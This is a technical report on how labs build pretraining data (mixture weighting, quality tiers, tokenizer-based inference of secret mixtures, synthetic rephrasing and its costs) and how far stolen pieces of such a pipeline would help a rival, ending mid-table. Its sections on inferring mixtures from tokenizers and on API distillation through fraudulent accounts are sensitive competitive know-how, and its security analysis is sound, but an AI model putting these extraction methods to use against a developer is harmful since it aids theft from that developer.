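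## How much to keep, how to mix it and how often to repeat it

A quality classifier ranks documents, but a lab still has to decide how many of the top-ranked documents to keep, how many training tokens each source should supply, and how often to repeat the best documents. Each source's share of the training tokens is called its mixture weight, and the weights add up to 1.

Reflection published the weights it used for Beam. The table gives tokens in trillions, and the repeats are averages:

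| Source | Unique tokens | Share of unique tokens | Training tokens | Share of training tokens | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English web | 5.52 | 40.2% | 8.33 | 35.0% | 1.5 |
| Multilingual web | 1.67 | 12.2% | 1.19 | 5.0% | 0.7 |
| Code | 3.65 | 26.6% | 8.44 | 35.5% | 2.3 |
| STEM | 2.69 | 19.6% | 5.68 | 23.9% | 2.1 |
| Other | 0.20 | 1.5% | 0.16 | 0.7% | 0.8 |

If Reflection had sampled every token equally often, Beam's training data would have been 27 percent code and 20 percent STEM. Reflection raised both shares by repeating its code and STEM sources more than twice on average, and it left at least 29 percent of its multilingual web text unused.

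The data mixture is the easiest part of a pipeline to steal because even a working version with dozens of sources fits on one page. An employee could photograph the page or, with time, memorize it.

### Finding the weights

The simplest rule is to sample each source in proportion to its size. Giving every source the same weight is just as easy, but small sources then repeat very often. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, a survey of the field, report that researchers still regard both as strong baselines. Developers of multilingual models often choose something in between by setting a "temperature" T:

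w_i = p_i^(1/T) / (p_1^(1/T) + … + p_m^(1/T))

Here p_i is the share of the available text that comes from source i, w_i is its weight in training, T is the temperature, and m is the number of sources. At T = 1 each source's weight equals its share, and at very high temperatures all the weights are nearly equal. The models listed in the survey used temperatures from 1.43 to 3.33. If a corpus is 90 percent English and 10 percent Hindi, a temperature of 3.33 raises Hindi's weight to 34 percent.

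DoReMi (2023) was an early attempt to learn the mixture weights instead. According to *FastMix* (2026), DoReMi trains a small proxy model, adjusts the weights based on the relative losses on different sources, and reuses them for the large model. RegMix (2024) trains hundreds of small models on random mixtures and fits a regression that predicts a model's results from the mixture weights. As *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) explains, this works only if a mixture that does relatively well for a small model also does relatively well for a large one.

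The Allen Institute for AI developed a refined version of this approach while building Olmo 3. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, set it out as an algorithm:

1. Divide the data into m domains, such as topics or programming languages. Count the tokens N_j in each domain j. Choose the length R of the final training run in tokens, and the largest acceptable number of repeats, k.
2. Draw at least 3(m + 1) random mixtures, centered on the domains' natural proportions.
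3. Train a model with 30 million parameters on each mixture for 3 billion tokens. Measure its error on every test task.
4. For each task i, fit a curve that predicts the error from the mixture p: f_i(p) = c_i + exp(A_i·p). The constant c_i and the list of numbers A_i come from the fit.
5. Find the mixture that minimizes the average predicted error plus λD(p, p₀), subject to p_j ≤ kN_j/R for every domain.

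D measures how far the mixture p is from the natural proportions p₀. The team penalized this distance because the regression's predictions are imperfect, and the mixture with the lowest predicted error may rank first only because of noise. With λ at 0.05, the chosen mixture had a slightly worse predicted error than the one chosen with no penalty, but it gave better results when the team trained 1-billion-parameter models.

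The cap in the last step prevents too much repetition. Without it, the algorithm's mixture repeated one domain five times, when the limit was four. The capped mixture also produced a better model.

For 24 domains, the algorithm needs 75 small models. Training all of them takes about 7 percent of the compute needed to train one 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, the size Chen, Murray and colleagues used to check their results. With 64 domains, a 1-billion-parameter model trained on their best mixture needed a third as many steps to match the final score of one trained on the natural proportions.

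One detail of this work shows why a thief might prefer code to a published description. RegMix recommended proxy models with 1 million parameters. Chen, Murray and colleagues found that models this small ranked mixtures poorly. Their rank correlation with 1-billion-parameter models was 0.73, compared with 0.90 for 30-million-parameter models. In RegMix's public code, they found that the "1M" model had closer to 15 million parameters, which is large enough to work well, so someone who followed only the paper would have gotten worse results.

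Newer methods need even less compute. *RegMix-D* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) fits its regression to the losses recorded throughout each small run, and changes the mixture as the large model trains. It beat RegMix with a quarter of the compute for small runs, although the large model had only 1 billion parameters. *FastMix* reports cutting the search for a mixture from hundreds of GPU-hours to about one.

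At these prices, stealing a mixture to avoid the search would hardly be worthwhile. But *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) warns that tests on very small models become inaccurate when the mixture also has to serve harder tasks such as mathematics and coding. Many model developers therefore test mixtures on mid-sized models, which costs more than many research institutes can afford. A stolen mixture would be most valuable if it came from tests like these.

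### Repeating better documents more often

Within a source, a lab can also give better documents more weight. Reflection adopted this idea, quality-aware upsampling, from Olmo 3. Reflection divided its English web text into twenty quality tiers with equal numbers of tokens and kept nine, or 45 percent of the text that had passed the rules. The repeat rates for these nine tiers fall exponentially from the best to the worst, with a cap of about 2 and an average of about 1.5.

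The following rates are invented but consistent with Reflection's description. The two best tiers repeat 2 times each, and the other seven repeat 1.93, 1.70, 1.49, 1.31, 1.16, 1.02 and 0.90 times, for an average of 1.5. Each rate after the third is 12 percent lower than the one before. A page in the best tier appears a little over twice as often as one in the ninth.

Reflection's real schedule was roughly 10 percent more compute-efficient than repeating all nine tiers equally. That gain is twice what Reflection treats as noise, and it required no new data. It would probably be smaller with a classifier that is worse at ranking the middle tiers. The method is public. *CuraWeb* describes a variant that favors top documents by combining their quality scores with a measure of diversity, so that the sampling doesn't concentrate on a few subjects.

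A model learns less from a document with each repetition. Chen, Murray and colleagues cite experiments by Muennighoff and colleagues in which up to four passes over the same data worked almost as well as fresh data, while further passes gave diminishing returns. All of Beam's averages are well below four passes.

The limit also differs between kinds of text. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) finds that the best number of repeats depends mainly on the domain and only mildly on model size. Models tolerate more repetition in domains where they can reach a lower loss. Code is usually easier to predict than prose, which may explain why Beam repeats its code more than its English web pages, though Reflection also wanted more code than it had.

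For a fixed number of training tokens, keeping less data means repeating it more. Reflection wanted 8.33 trillion training tokens of English web text. If its final tiers were equal in size, each held about 0.6 trillion unique tokens. Reflection kept nine tiers, which meant repeating them 1.5 times on average. Keeping six would have meant 2.3 times, and keeping three 4.5 times. A stricter cutoff would have raised the average quality of the pages but required more repetition than is safe.

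Repetition also makes the effects of a mixture harder to predict. *InfoLaw* (2026) finds that ordinary formulas relating loss to compute work well only when the data isn't repeated. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) reports that a formula ignoring repetition can fit the original experiments reasonably well but fail when data is repeated many times.

### Inferring a mixture without stealing it

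Outsiders can learn something about a secret mixture from the model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Companies often publish their tokenizers, even for closed models, so customers can estimate what a query will cost. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) showed how much these tokenizers reveal about the mixture.

Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. The training program starts with single bytes, finds the most frequent pair of neighboring tokens in a sample of text, merges the pair into a new token, and repeats this tens of thousands of times. The finished tokenizer lists the merges in order, so each entry shows which pair was most common at that point. In GPT-4o's tokenizer, the 52nd merge joined a semicolon to a line break, a strong sign of code in the sample.

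Each merge puts a limit on the possible mixtures. Suppose the sample contained only English and Python, and α is the English share. Pair A occurs 10 times per thousand tokens in English and 2 times in Python, while pair B occurs 4 times in English and 12 in Python. If the tokenizer merged A before B, then:

10α + 2(1 − α) ≥ 4α + 12(1 − α)

This means α must be at least 0.625, and a later merge might show that it can't be more than 0.64. Hayase and colleagues collect these limits from thousands of merges and use linear programming to find the shares that violate them least. They need only the tokenizer, about a gigabyte of sample text per category, and at most a day of computing.

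On tokenizers the researchers had trained themselves, the method's typical error was about 0.02 percentage points for mixtures of five languages and about 1.3 points for mixtures of five kinds of English text, such as books and web pages. For commercial tokenizers, the method's estimates were 63 percent code in GPT-3.5's sample, 39 percent non-English text in GPT-4o's, and 58 percent code in the sample behind the first two generations of Claude.

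However, these are shares of the text used to train the tokenizer, which may be quite different from the model's training data. Meta reported that 4.5 percent of the first Llama's training data came from books and 82 percent from two web corpora. Hayase and colleagues inferred that its tokenizer's training text was 23 percent books and 11 percent web text. They suspect that Meta trained the tokenizer on a different mixture. Developers also reuse tokenizers. Most of Llama 3's merges come from GPT-3.5's tokenizer, so those merges contain no information about Meta's data.

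Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) went further and estimated how common each token was (*Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?*). Tokens are numbered in the order of the merges, and the relationship between a token's number and its frequency has a similar shape in very different corpora. They measured that relationship in public text and applied it to the tokenizer of SmolLM, one of the few models whose training data is public. Their estimates were off by an average of 5.7 percent of the true value for single tokens and about 6 percent for the shares of SmolLM's three sources, compared with 9 percent for those shares using the older method.

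Zhang and colleagues couldn't check their method on ChatGPT, Qwen or DeepSeek because the companies have not released the training data. A lab can block this kind of inference by keeping its tokenizer private, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.

Even a perfect estimate would leave out much of what a stolen mixture contains. A tokenizer doesn't show how a lab divided its web pages into quality tiers, or whether the sample contained the same page twice or two similar pages. An outsider might learn that a lab used a lot of code, but not which code it discarded.

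### Adapting a stolen mixture

There is good evidence that data mixtures transfer between model sizes. *Domain2Vec* (2025) tested six blends of two corpora and found almost the same ranking at 83 million and 1.6 billion parameters on the same validation text, though the ranking changed considerably when that text was different. In *MergeMix* (2026), a mixture for a later stage of training, chosen with an 8-billion-parameter model, beat a hand-tuned mixture at 16 billion parameters.

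Mixtures transfer less well when a source runs out. Suppose a thief wants to train on 23.8 trillion tokens with Beam's mixture weights but has only 1 trillion unique tokens of code. The thief would have to repeat the code 8.4 times on average. With a limit of four passes, code could supply at most 17 percent of the mixture, and other sources would have to fill the gap. Chen, Murray and colleagues saw this effect when they varied the limit on repeats. With a looser limit, their algorithm gave more weight to pages about software development and less to literature, which had mostly been a substitute.

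A thief with all of Beam's data but a tenth of its token budget would have more code than they needed. If they copied Beam's mixture weights, they would train on 0.84 trillion of the 3.65 trillion code tokens available. They could discard three quarters of the code without having to repeat any, so a much stricter filter than Reflection's would probably work better.

*Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) therefore treats the best weights as a function of both model size and the number of training tokens. The researchers fit a formula to models with fewer than 1 billion parameters and use it to predict the best mixture for models of around 8 billion. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) argues that many small mixture experiments fail to predict larger runs because the amount of repetition differs. Reflection avoids this problem by shrinking its sources in proportion to the length of each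 test.

A thief wouldn't have to start from scratch, though. Labs face a similar problem whenever they add or remove a dataset, and Chen, Murray and colleagues found a solution that takes little compute. They keep the old proportions among the unchanged domains, treat those domains as a single source, and recalculate only its total weight and the weights of the changed domains. For example, if three old domains had weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, and a new domain gets 0.6, the old ones become 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2.

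Over five updates that ended with 64 domains, this method achieved 95 percent of the improvement from recalculating everything each time, and needed 216 small models instead of 832. A thief could use the same method to keep the stolen proportions for sources it also has, and run new tests for the rest. The result would probably be worst where the thief's own sources affect the same skills as the stolen ones. When Chen, Murray and colleagues added code repositories to a web corpus, for instance, they had to recalculate the weight of web pages about software.

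### Whether large models need filters at all

The best cutoff for quality may depend on the training budget even more than the mixture does. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, argue that with enough compute the best filter is no filter. They started with random samples from the 240-trillion-token pool used in DCLM. The smallest sample had about 670 million tokens, and they made five filtered versions of it:

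| Filter | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|
| At least two common English words, such as "the" | 50.4% |
| No excessive repetition | 45.3% |
| English only | 28.2% |
| All the RefinedWeb rules | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline's full pipeline | 2.1% |

They then trained models on all six datasets, repeating each one until the loss stopped improving or their compute ran out. The models ranged from 15 million to 7 billion parameters. The main measure was the average loss on samples of three cleaner corpora: C4, FineWeb-Edu and Cosmopedia, which is synthetic text.

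Models with 15 million parameters never did as well on unfiltered text as on text from the four looser filters. Models with 330 million or more did better on unfiltered text than on any of the five filtered versions after enough training, and larger models reached that point earlier. Unfiltered text was the worst choice at small compute budgets and the best at large ones.

The filtered sets did worse partly because they were so small. DCLM's pipeline left only about 14 million tokens, which a large model can soon memorize. But when Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline, the unfiltered text still did better.

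Mohri and colleagues also added junk to the sample. Documents made of random letters did little harm to large models. Adding web pages with their words shuffled helped a 330-million-parameter model after about 11 billion training tokens, unless the junk outnumbered the real text eight to one. They suggest that a large model can learn to tell junk from normal text, and that it can learn even from a scrambled sentence about France and Paris that the two are connected. They expect false statements to be more harmful, but in a small search for pages related to exam questions, pages that supported the right answer were at least ten times as common as pages that contradicted it.

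Mohri and colleagues tested whether the result would hold for larger samples by comparing unfiltered text with only the RefinedWeb version, using samples of up to 10 billion tokens. With a 1-billion-parameter model, unfiltered text outperformed the filtered version after about one pass over the 670-million-token sample, three passes over a 2-billion-token sample, and ten over the largest. An 80-million-parameter model never reached that point on the largest sample. Extending these trends to the full 240 trillion tokens, they predict that unfiltered text could perform better from about 10^30 FLOPs. The estimate is similar whether they assume four passes over the data or 600 training tokens per parameter.

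No known training run has come close to the predicted 10^30 FLOPs. Mohri and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the largest had used about 5 × 10^26, or one two-thousandth of that amount, though the record may be higher now. By the usual formula (six times active parameters times tokens), Beam used about 3.3 × 10^24, or roughly one 300,000th. Using 10^30 FLOPs on four passes would require a model with about 170 trillion parameters, nearly 350 times Beam's total. At 600 tokens per parameter, the same compute would train a 17-trillion-parameter model on the whole pool about 42 times.

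The projection is also shaky. It extrapolates the sample size by a factor of 24,000 and assumes a competitor that filters only with RefinedWeb's rules. A lab with a better filter, or with PDFs, purchased data and synthetic text to add, would run out of good text later, which would probably move the crossing point further away. The models were all dense, meaning they use every parameter for every token, while Beam and many other large models are not. The small samples also contained far fewer duplicates than the full crawl does. The experiments only compared sampling all pages equally with sampling a filtered set equally. A lab could keep nearly everything and still repeat its best pages more often, which might beat both.

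Reflection's tests show a similar but much weaker trend, with the best number of quality tiers rising from three to six as models grew. The tests shrink the available data along with the training run, so keeping three tiers meant the same number of repeats at every size. Running out of text sooner therefore doesn't explain why larger models did better with more tiers. Either repetition hurt them more, or they benefited more from mediocre pages, as Mohri and colleagues would expect.

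Yet filtering stayed useful throughout. The twenty tiers covered only text that had already passed deduplication and the rules, and the whole pipeline discarded 93 percent of ordinary English text. Reflection's sweep tested only one classifier on one corpus, and the choice of nine tiers was an extrapolation.

Two studies cited by Mohri and colleagues fall between these results. Goyal and colleagues found that the best filter for models trained on images and text becomes looser as compute grows. Fang and colleagues found that, at low compute, training repeatedly on strictly filtered text could beat training once on a larger, more loosely filtered set.

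### How long a stolen threshold stays useful

Reflection's figures allow a rough guess at how fast the best cutoff changes with compute. If its sweep covered the full range of its test models, from 300 million to 6 billion active parameters, compute rose about 400-fold while the best share doubled. On that trend, a thief with a hundredth of Beam's compute should keep about 26 percent of the ranked text instead of 45, and a lab with ten times Beam's compute should keep about 59 percent. These estimates are imprecise because the trend rests on only two points, but the best share seems to change slowly. A copied threshold would probably still work fairly well for a run of similar size on similar data.

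It would be a poor choice for a much smaller run or for a thief with much less text, and it would become outdated as the thief's training runs grew.

The classifier would remain useful even as labs loosened the cutoff and kept more text, because they would still have to decide which pages to repeat. Mohri and colleagues cite a forecast that the largest training runs will reach 10^29 FLOPs by 2030. At the same growth rate, they would reach 10^30 around 2032. A better public classifier would probably make a stolen one obsolete well before then.

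## Text rewritten or generated by models

A lab that is running short of good web pages can have a language model write more text. The model that does the writing is called the teacher model, and its output is called synthetic data. There are two ways to produce it:

- Rephrasing. The teacher reads an existing document and rewrites it, perhaps as an encyclopedia article or a set of questions and answers. In principle, all the facts come from the document.
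- Generation. The teacher starts from a topic, some keywords or a short seed passage and writes something new, such as a textbook chapter. Most of the facts come from what the teacher learned in its own training.

The usefulness of stolen code depends partly on whether the teacher model rephrases existing text or generates new text. Rephrasing only requires following instructions and writing clearly, which many public models can do. Generating new text also requires knowledge of the subject, so the code could be less useful to a thief who doesn't have the lab's best model.

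### Rephrasing web pages

In *Rephrasing the Web*, Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) introduced the method now known as WRAP. They had Mistral-7B, an open-weight model, rewrite documents from C4 in several styles, including a Wikipedia-like style and a question-and-answer format. They gave the model at most 300 tokens at a time because it tended to lose information from longer passages. They then trained models on equal parts original and rewritten text.

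A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 85 billion tokens of C4 and rewrites of that text averaged 49.4 percent on eight tests of general understanding. Models trained only on C4 averaged about 47.4 percent, and doubling the amount of C4 from 85 to 170 billion tokens made no difference. Maini and colleagues estimate that WRAP, their rephrasing method, made training about three times as fast. They conclude that rephrasing helps a model learn faster but can't give it new knowledge.

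One of their results suggests an exception. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, a model trained only on rewritten text scored 44.0, compared with 34.1 for one trained on the original text. They suspect that the teacher corrected mistakes while rewriting, which would mean that some of its knowledge got into the text.

Nvidia used the method on a much larger scale for Nemotron-CC, in five steps:

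1. Choose the source. Su and colleagues took 403 billion tokens of low-quality pages and 451 billion tokens of high-quality ones. They left out the middle for lack of time and computing.
2. Choose the prompts. The low-quality pages needed cleaning, so the team used WRAP's Wikipedia prompt. For the good pages they wanted variety, so they added four more prompts, which asked for question-and-answer pairs, a concise version, a passage containing only the useful knowledge, and a list of key facts.
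3. Run the teacher. The team used Mistral NeMo, an open-weight model with 12 billion parameters. Long inputs led to oversimplified answers, so they split documents into pieces, with limits of 512 to 2,000 tokens depending on the prompt.
4. Clean the output. Scripts deleted unfinished answers and anything under 50 tokens, and removed openings such as "Here is a paraphrased version:".
5. Mix. The finished corpus had 4.4 trillion original tokens and 1.9 trillion synthetic ones.

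The teacher model generated 1.54 trillion synthetic tokens from the good pages, or 3.4 for every original token. A lab can train on these instead of repeating its best pages. In one test, Su and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a mixture that repeated good pages eight times. Replacing four of the repeats with synthetic versions raised the average score over ten tasks from 55.8 to 56.7. Rewriting low-quality pages helped more, raising the average from 52.5 to 54.0, but the MMLU score fell from 48.2 to 47.1. The team thought the teacher might have introduced errors, but they never checked the rewritten text against its sources.

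DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, reports larger gains in *BeyondWeb* (Maini, Dorna and colleagues, 2025). It trained 8-billion-parameter models on 180 billion tokens and tested them on 14 benchmarks. The model trained on text from DatologyAI's own system averaged 63.7, compared with 61.1 for the model trained on Nemotron-CC's best synthetic text and 56.6 for the one trained on RedPajama, a lightly filtered web corpus. DatologyAI's model reached the RedPajama model's final score 7.7 times as fast.

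These are a vendor's claims about its own product. Part of the gain over RedPajama probably came from better pages rather than from the rewriting, because DatologyAI rewrote pages selected from DCLM's corpus. The gain of 2.6 points over Nvidia's text is more informative because that text also came from selected pages. *BeyondWeb* also lists Kimi K2 (from the Chinese company Moonshot), Qwen-2.5, Grok and GPT-5 as models whose developers have reported substantial use of rephrasing or gains from it, so the basic idea is already public.

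The choice of prompt strongly affects how well the trained model scores. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, compared 12 prompts using the same teacher and the same source pages from FineWeb. For each prompt, they trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on 21 billion tokens, half of them synthetic, and averaged its scores on 12 benchmarks. The worst prompt, Nvidia's request for useful knowledge, scored 11.81. The best, which turns a page into a mathematical word problem with a worked solution, scored 15.31. DCLM's corpus without rewriting scored 13.77, and only one of the eight older prompts clearly beat it.

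Some of this gain may come from text that looks like the tests. Turning pages into tables with a question and answer raised the score on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, by almost 19 points, which alone adds about 1.6 points to the average. The finished table dataset beat DCLM by 3.4 points overall.

### How strong the teacher has to be

Rephrasing seems to work well with small teachers. In the WRAP experiments, text from teachers with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters gave better results than text from one with 13 billion. Two later studies varied the teacher's size within a single family of models. The scores in the second column are not comparable with the others because they come from different tests:

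| Teacher's parameters | *BeyondWeb*, training a 1B model | Niklaus and colleagues, training a 1.2B model | Niklaus and colleagues, training a 6.2B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270 million | – | 13.80 | 14.39 |
| 1 billion | 47.3 | 15.31 | 16.85 |
| 3 billion | 48.8 | – | – |
| 4 billion | – | 15.06 | 16.69 |
| 8 billion | 49.2 | – | – |
| 12 billion | – | 14.68 | 17.06 |
| 27 billion | – | 14.76 | 16.69 |

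Both studies found little benefit from very large teachers, but they disagree about where the gains stop. Most of the differences above 1 billion parameters in the last two columns are small enough to be noise, since Niklaus and colleagues found that scores varied by 0.16 to 0.49 between seeds.

A teacher's general ability also doesn't reliably predict how useful its text is for training. *BeyondWeb* compared four teachers with 7 to 14 billion parameters. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest benchmark scores but produced the best training text, although all four results were within a point of one another. In a German example from *From Data to Device*, Qwen3-8B rewrote 84 billion tokens of pages that a classifier had rated as mediocre. A model trained only on the rewrites did about as well as models trained on pages with better ratings.

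Some evidence suggests that stronger teachers help. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) reports that a Llama model with 1 billion parameters was too weak to produce useful rewrites. Harder prompts may also need better teachers. One prompt in the Niklaus study has the teacher reason about a page and plan before rewriting it, and the score rose from 13.72 with a 1-billion-parameter teacher to 14.58 with a 4-billion-parameter one. All of these experiments also trained fairly small models, and a flaw in the teacher's reasoning might matter more to a frontier model that already writes well.

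A teacher's training can matter more than its size. *RePro* (2025) describes a 4-billion-parameter teacher trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for both the quality of the rewritten text and its faithfulness to the source. Models trained on its rewrites were better than those trained on rewrites from GPT-4o, a much stronger model that had only a prompt to guide it. A lab with a teacher like this would have one more small file worth stealing, 8 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

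Most of this evidence concerns rephrasing, and it is less clear how much generation depends on the teacher. Hugging Face generated Cosmopedia, an open collection of textbooks, blog posts and stories, with Mixtral 8x7B, a larger model than most of the teachers above. *BeyondWeb* found that Cosmopedia was hardly better for training than plain summaries of web pages by an 8-billion-parameter model (47.1 against 46.7). This suggests that much of the benefit came from packing information into fewer words, which doesn't require a knowledgeable teacher. But these were tests of general knowledge on a small model, and writing correct solutions to problems does require a teacher that can solve them.

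### How much synthetic text to use

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters to find the best mixture of synthetic and web text. In long training runs, models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached a given loss 5 to 10 times as fast as models trained on web text alone. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on web text alone. The web text came from Common Crawl without quality filtering, so a lab that filters its web text with a good classifier should expect a much smaller gain.

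Generated textbooks were riskier than rephrased text. A mixture with one third textbooks beat web text alone after about 20 billion tokens, but a mixture with two thirds did worse than web text, and textbooks alone did worse still. The textbook mixtures also showed signs of model collapse, a loss of quality and variety that can occur when models learn from other models' output. Rephrased text showed no such signs after one round, but the experiments did not test repeated rounds.

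Kang and colleagues found that the best share of rephrased text was around 30 percent. In the Niklaus study, every share from 10 to 90 percent helped, with the best results between 60 and 80. The choice of measure probably explains much of the difference. Kang and colleagues measured loss on mostly natural text, while many of the benchmarks in the Niklaus study consist of questions and answers, which resemble the synthetic text. Kang and colleagues also found that larger models tolerated less synthetic text, so a very high share would be risky for a frontier lab.

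Original text supplies variety that teacher models tend to remove. Models trained only on synthetic text did worse on tests of everyday common sense, such as HellaSwag, and mixing in web pages recovered much of the loss. Teacher models also repeat themselves. When Niklaus and colleagues collected 10,000 math problems from Qwen3, 7,619 began with the same word, "Problem:". SmolLM2, a model of the same size, followed instructions less well, and in a smaller sample only 68 percent of its answers had a complete solution, compared with all of Qwen3's. But its text was more varied, and models trained on it performed better.

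A pipeline's usual quality checks could easily miss this problem, because each document looks fine on its own. It may also appear only in long training runs. *BeyondWeb* found that the gains from rewriting everything as questions and answers leveled off as training continued, while a more varied set of prompts kept helping.

### Beam's loop of generating, checking and repairing

Reflection used synthetic text in Beam's midtraining, a shorter stage that follows pretraining and concentrates on skills such as mathematics and programming. The first part of midtraining used 850 billion tokens, 90 percent of them new data. Reflection describes a common process behind most of it:

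1. Collect seeds from real sources, such as research papers, licensed textbooks, programming contests and code repositories. Sort them by topic and fill in the gaps.
2. Have a model turn each seed into a candidate. For example, it might take a calculation from a paper, supply the context and hide the answer, which makes a self-contained problem.
3. Check the candidate. Depending on the material, the pipeline compares it with a published answer, runs the code, asks a judge model, or has several models solve the problem to see whether they agree.
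4. Accept the candidate, discard it or send it back for repair. The number of retries is limited.

For some programming problems, Reflection had correct solutions but no tests. It built the tests from cases on which several solutions agreed, then confirmed that trusted solutions passed and known wrong ones failed. It also measured how often Beam solved each problem, and chose problems that were difficult but not impossible for the model.

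The process combines rephrasing with generation. The seeds supply much of the knowledge, but a model has to fill in steps that a paper leaves out and sometimes solve a problem from scratch. Reflection used many open models for separate tasks, including cleaning seeds, rewriting, solving and checking. This kept any one model's tendencies from dominating the data, and it shows that a lab can build such a system without a stronger private teacher model.

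### What a trillion tokens would cost

Niklaus and colleagues used their results to build FinePhrase, an open dataset of 486 billion synthetic tokens. The teacher, SmolLM2, has 1.7 billion parameters and produced about 33.1 million tokens per hour on each H100 chip. At that rate, a trillion tokens would take

1,000,000,000,000 / 33,100,000 ≈ 30,000 chip-hours

REWIRE, an earlier dataset, used a teacher with 70 billion parameters. Niklaus and colleagues estimate that it took about 352,000 H100 hours to generate 400 billion tokens, or 880,000 hours per trillion. With 1,000 chips, the small teacher would finish a trillion tokens in 30 hours and the large one in 37 days. At an assumed price of $2.50 per chip-hour, this would cost about $75,000 with the small teacher and $2.2 million with the large one.

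These figures are for a trillion tokens of output. Nvidia's Wikipedia prompt shortened low-quality pages by about 17 percent, so a trillion tokens of rewritten text would need about 1.2 trillion tokens of source pages.

Beam's pretraining took about 4 million chip-hours. The small teacher would add less than 1 percent to that and the large one about 22 percent, and both shares would be smaller on Beam's faster chips. The work can also run on scattered or idle machines, as Maini and colleagues point out, because each document is a separate job. For rephrasing, computing is therefore not much of an obstacle for anyone who can already train a large model. Beam's loop would take more computing per accepted token because it also includes checks, retries and discarded candidates.

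### Stolen prompts without the private teacher

A thief could use a lab's rephrasing prompts almost immediately, because open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters are good enough to run them. The prompts would fit in a few kilobytes. In the Niklaus study, the best and worst prompts differed by 3.5 points, far more than any two teacher models above 1 billion parameters did.

But the public baseline is already high. Niklaus and colleagues released all their prompts, their code and the finished dataset. A stolen set would be valuable only to the extent that it was better than these, and there is little evidence on whether a lab's set would be. Niklaus and colleagues compared their prompts with two simple ones from *BeyondWeb* (summarize the page, or continue it), but not with DatologyAI's full system. A lab's set might also be more varied, which would matter most in long training runs, and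 those are expensive for outsiders to test.

The code for generating and checking problems would keep much of its value with a weaker teacher, as long as the checks are reliable. If a teacher solves a problem in 5 percent of attempts, the chance of at least one correct solution in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 percent, and the checks can pick it out. A thief could therefore make up for a weaker model by spending more on computing. This fails for problems the teacher never solves, and it works badly for explanations or essays, which have no answer to check. The thief would also have to choose problems of the right difficulty for its own model.

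Open models are now strong enough to do most of this work. Beam is one of them, so a thief could use it to make the kind of data that Reflection made with older models. A private model would give a lab an advantage mainly on the hardest problems and in subjects where correctness is difficult to verify.

A thief who wanted the benefit of that teacher would do better to steal the finished text. At FineWeb's ratio of size to tokens, a trillion synthetic tokens would take up about 3 terabytes, which could be copied over a one-gigabit connection in six and a half hours. The thief would not have to repeat any of the computation used to generate them.

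### Distillation through a public interface

A rival can also get text from a lab's model without breaking in, by paying for access and saving the answers. Training on those answers is a form of distillation. Labs routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but distilling a competitor's model is disputed.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, it accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million Claude responses (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). On September 8, US agencies issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies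 Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*, none of these disclosures measures how much China's AI industry as a whole relies on distillation.

China has objected to the accusations. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article in the state-run *Global Times*, Chen and Zhang (2026) quote a former research director at the Chinese AI company SenseTime who calls distillation a widely used technique and the allegations an attempt to hold China back. Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that the Chinese government has warned of countermeasures if the United States tries to restrict Chinese models.

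The 28 million responses are a small amount of data by pretraining standards. At 2,000 tokens each, they would total 56 billion tokens, about 0.2 percent of Beam's pretraining data but nearly 7 percent of the first part of its midtraining. A rival would get more out of them by using them as examples to train models that grade or rephrase other text. 16 million exchanges could provide about 35 times the 460,000 grades used to train FineWeb-Edu's classifier. Strong models' answers can also help train a small model to rephrase trillions of tokens cheaply.

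Distillation could also make stolen code more useful. A thief with a lab's generation prompts could run them on the lab's public model, which may be similar to its private teacher model. This would work only for modest amounts of text, and it would be risky because the lab could watch for outside users sending its prompts.

Martindale reports that direct attacks may be fairly easy to stop, but that buying conversations from third parties is much harder to prevent. Blocking suspicious accounts would not reliably prevent such purchases, because the buyer never has to contact the lab and the original customer may have had an ordinary reason for every question.

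The law is unsettled. Anthropic says the campaigns violated its terms of service and regional restrictions, but a contract is hard to enforce against a foreign company using false names, and someone who buys saved conversations may never have agreed to the terms. Copyright is a weak basis for a claim in the United States, where a work needs a human author. The main federal trade-secret law treats misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret but allows reverse engineering. Fraudulent accounts could count against a distiller, but a lab would still have to show that answers it sells to millions of customers reveal a secret. It would have a simpler case against someone who had copied its prompts and code.

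## Licensed, private and purchased data that code cannot supply

Even a complete copy of a lab's pipeline would lack much of the text that the pipeline processes. A lab may have years of web crawls, pages bought from vendors, licensed news, scanned books and records of conversations with its customers. This data explains part of the gap between team B, which has the stolen recipe, and team C, the lab itself. How much of the gap it explains depends on how easily a thief could get similar data elsewhere and how much the data improves a model.

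The table gives a rough judgment of the first question for each kind of source:

| Source | Could a thief buy it? | Could a thief recreate it? |
|---|---|---|
| The lab's own crawls | Probably not | Only pages still online and open to crawlers |
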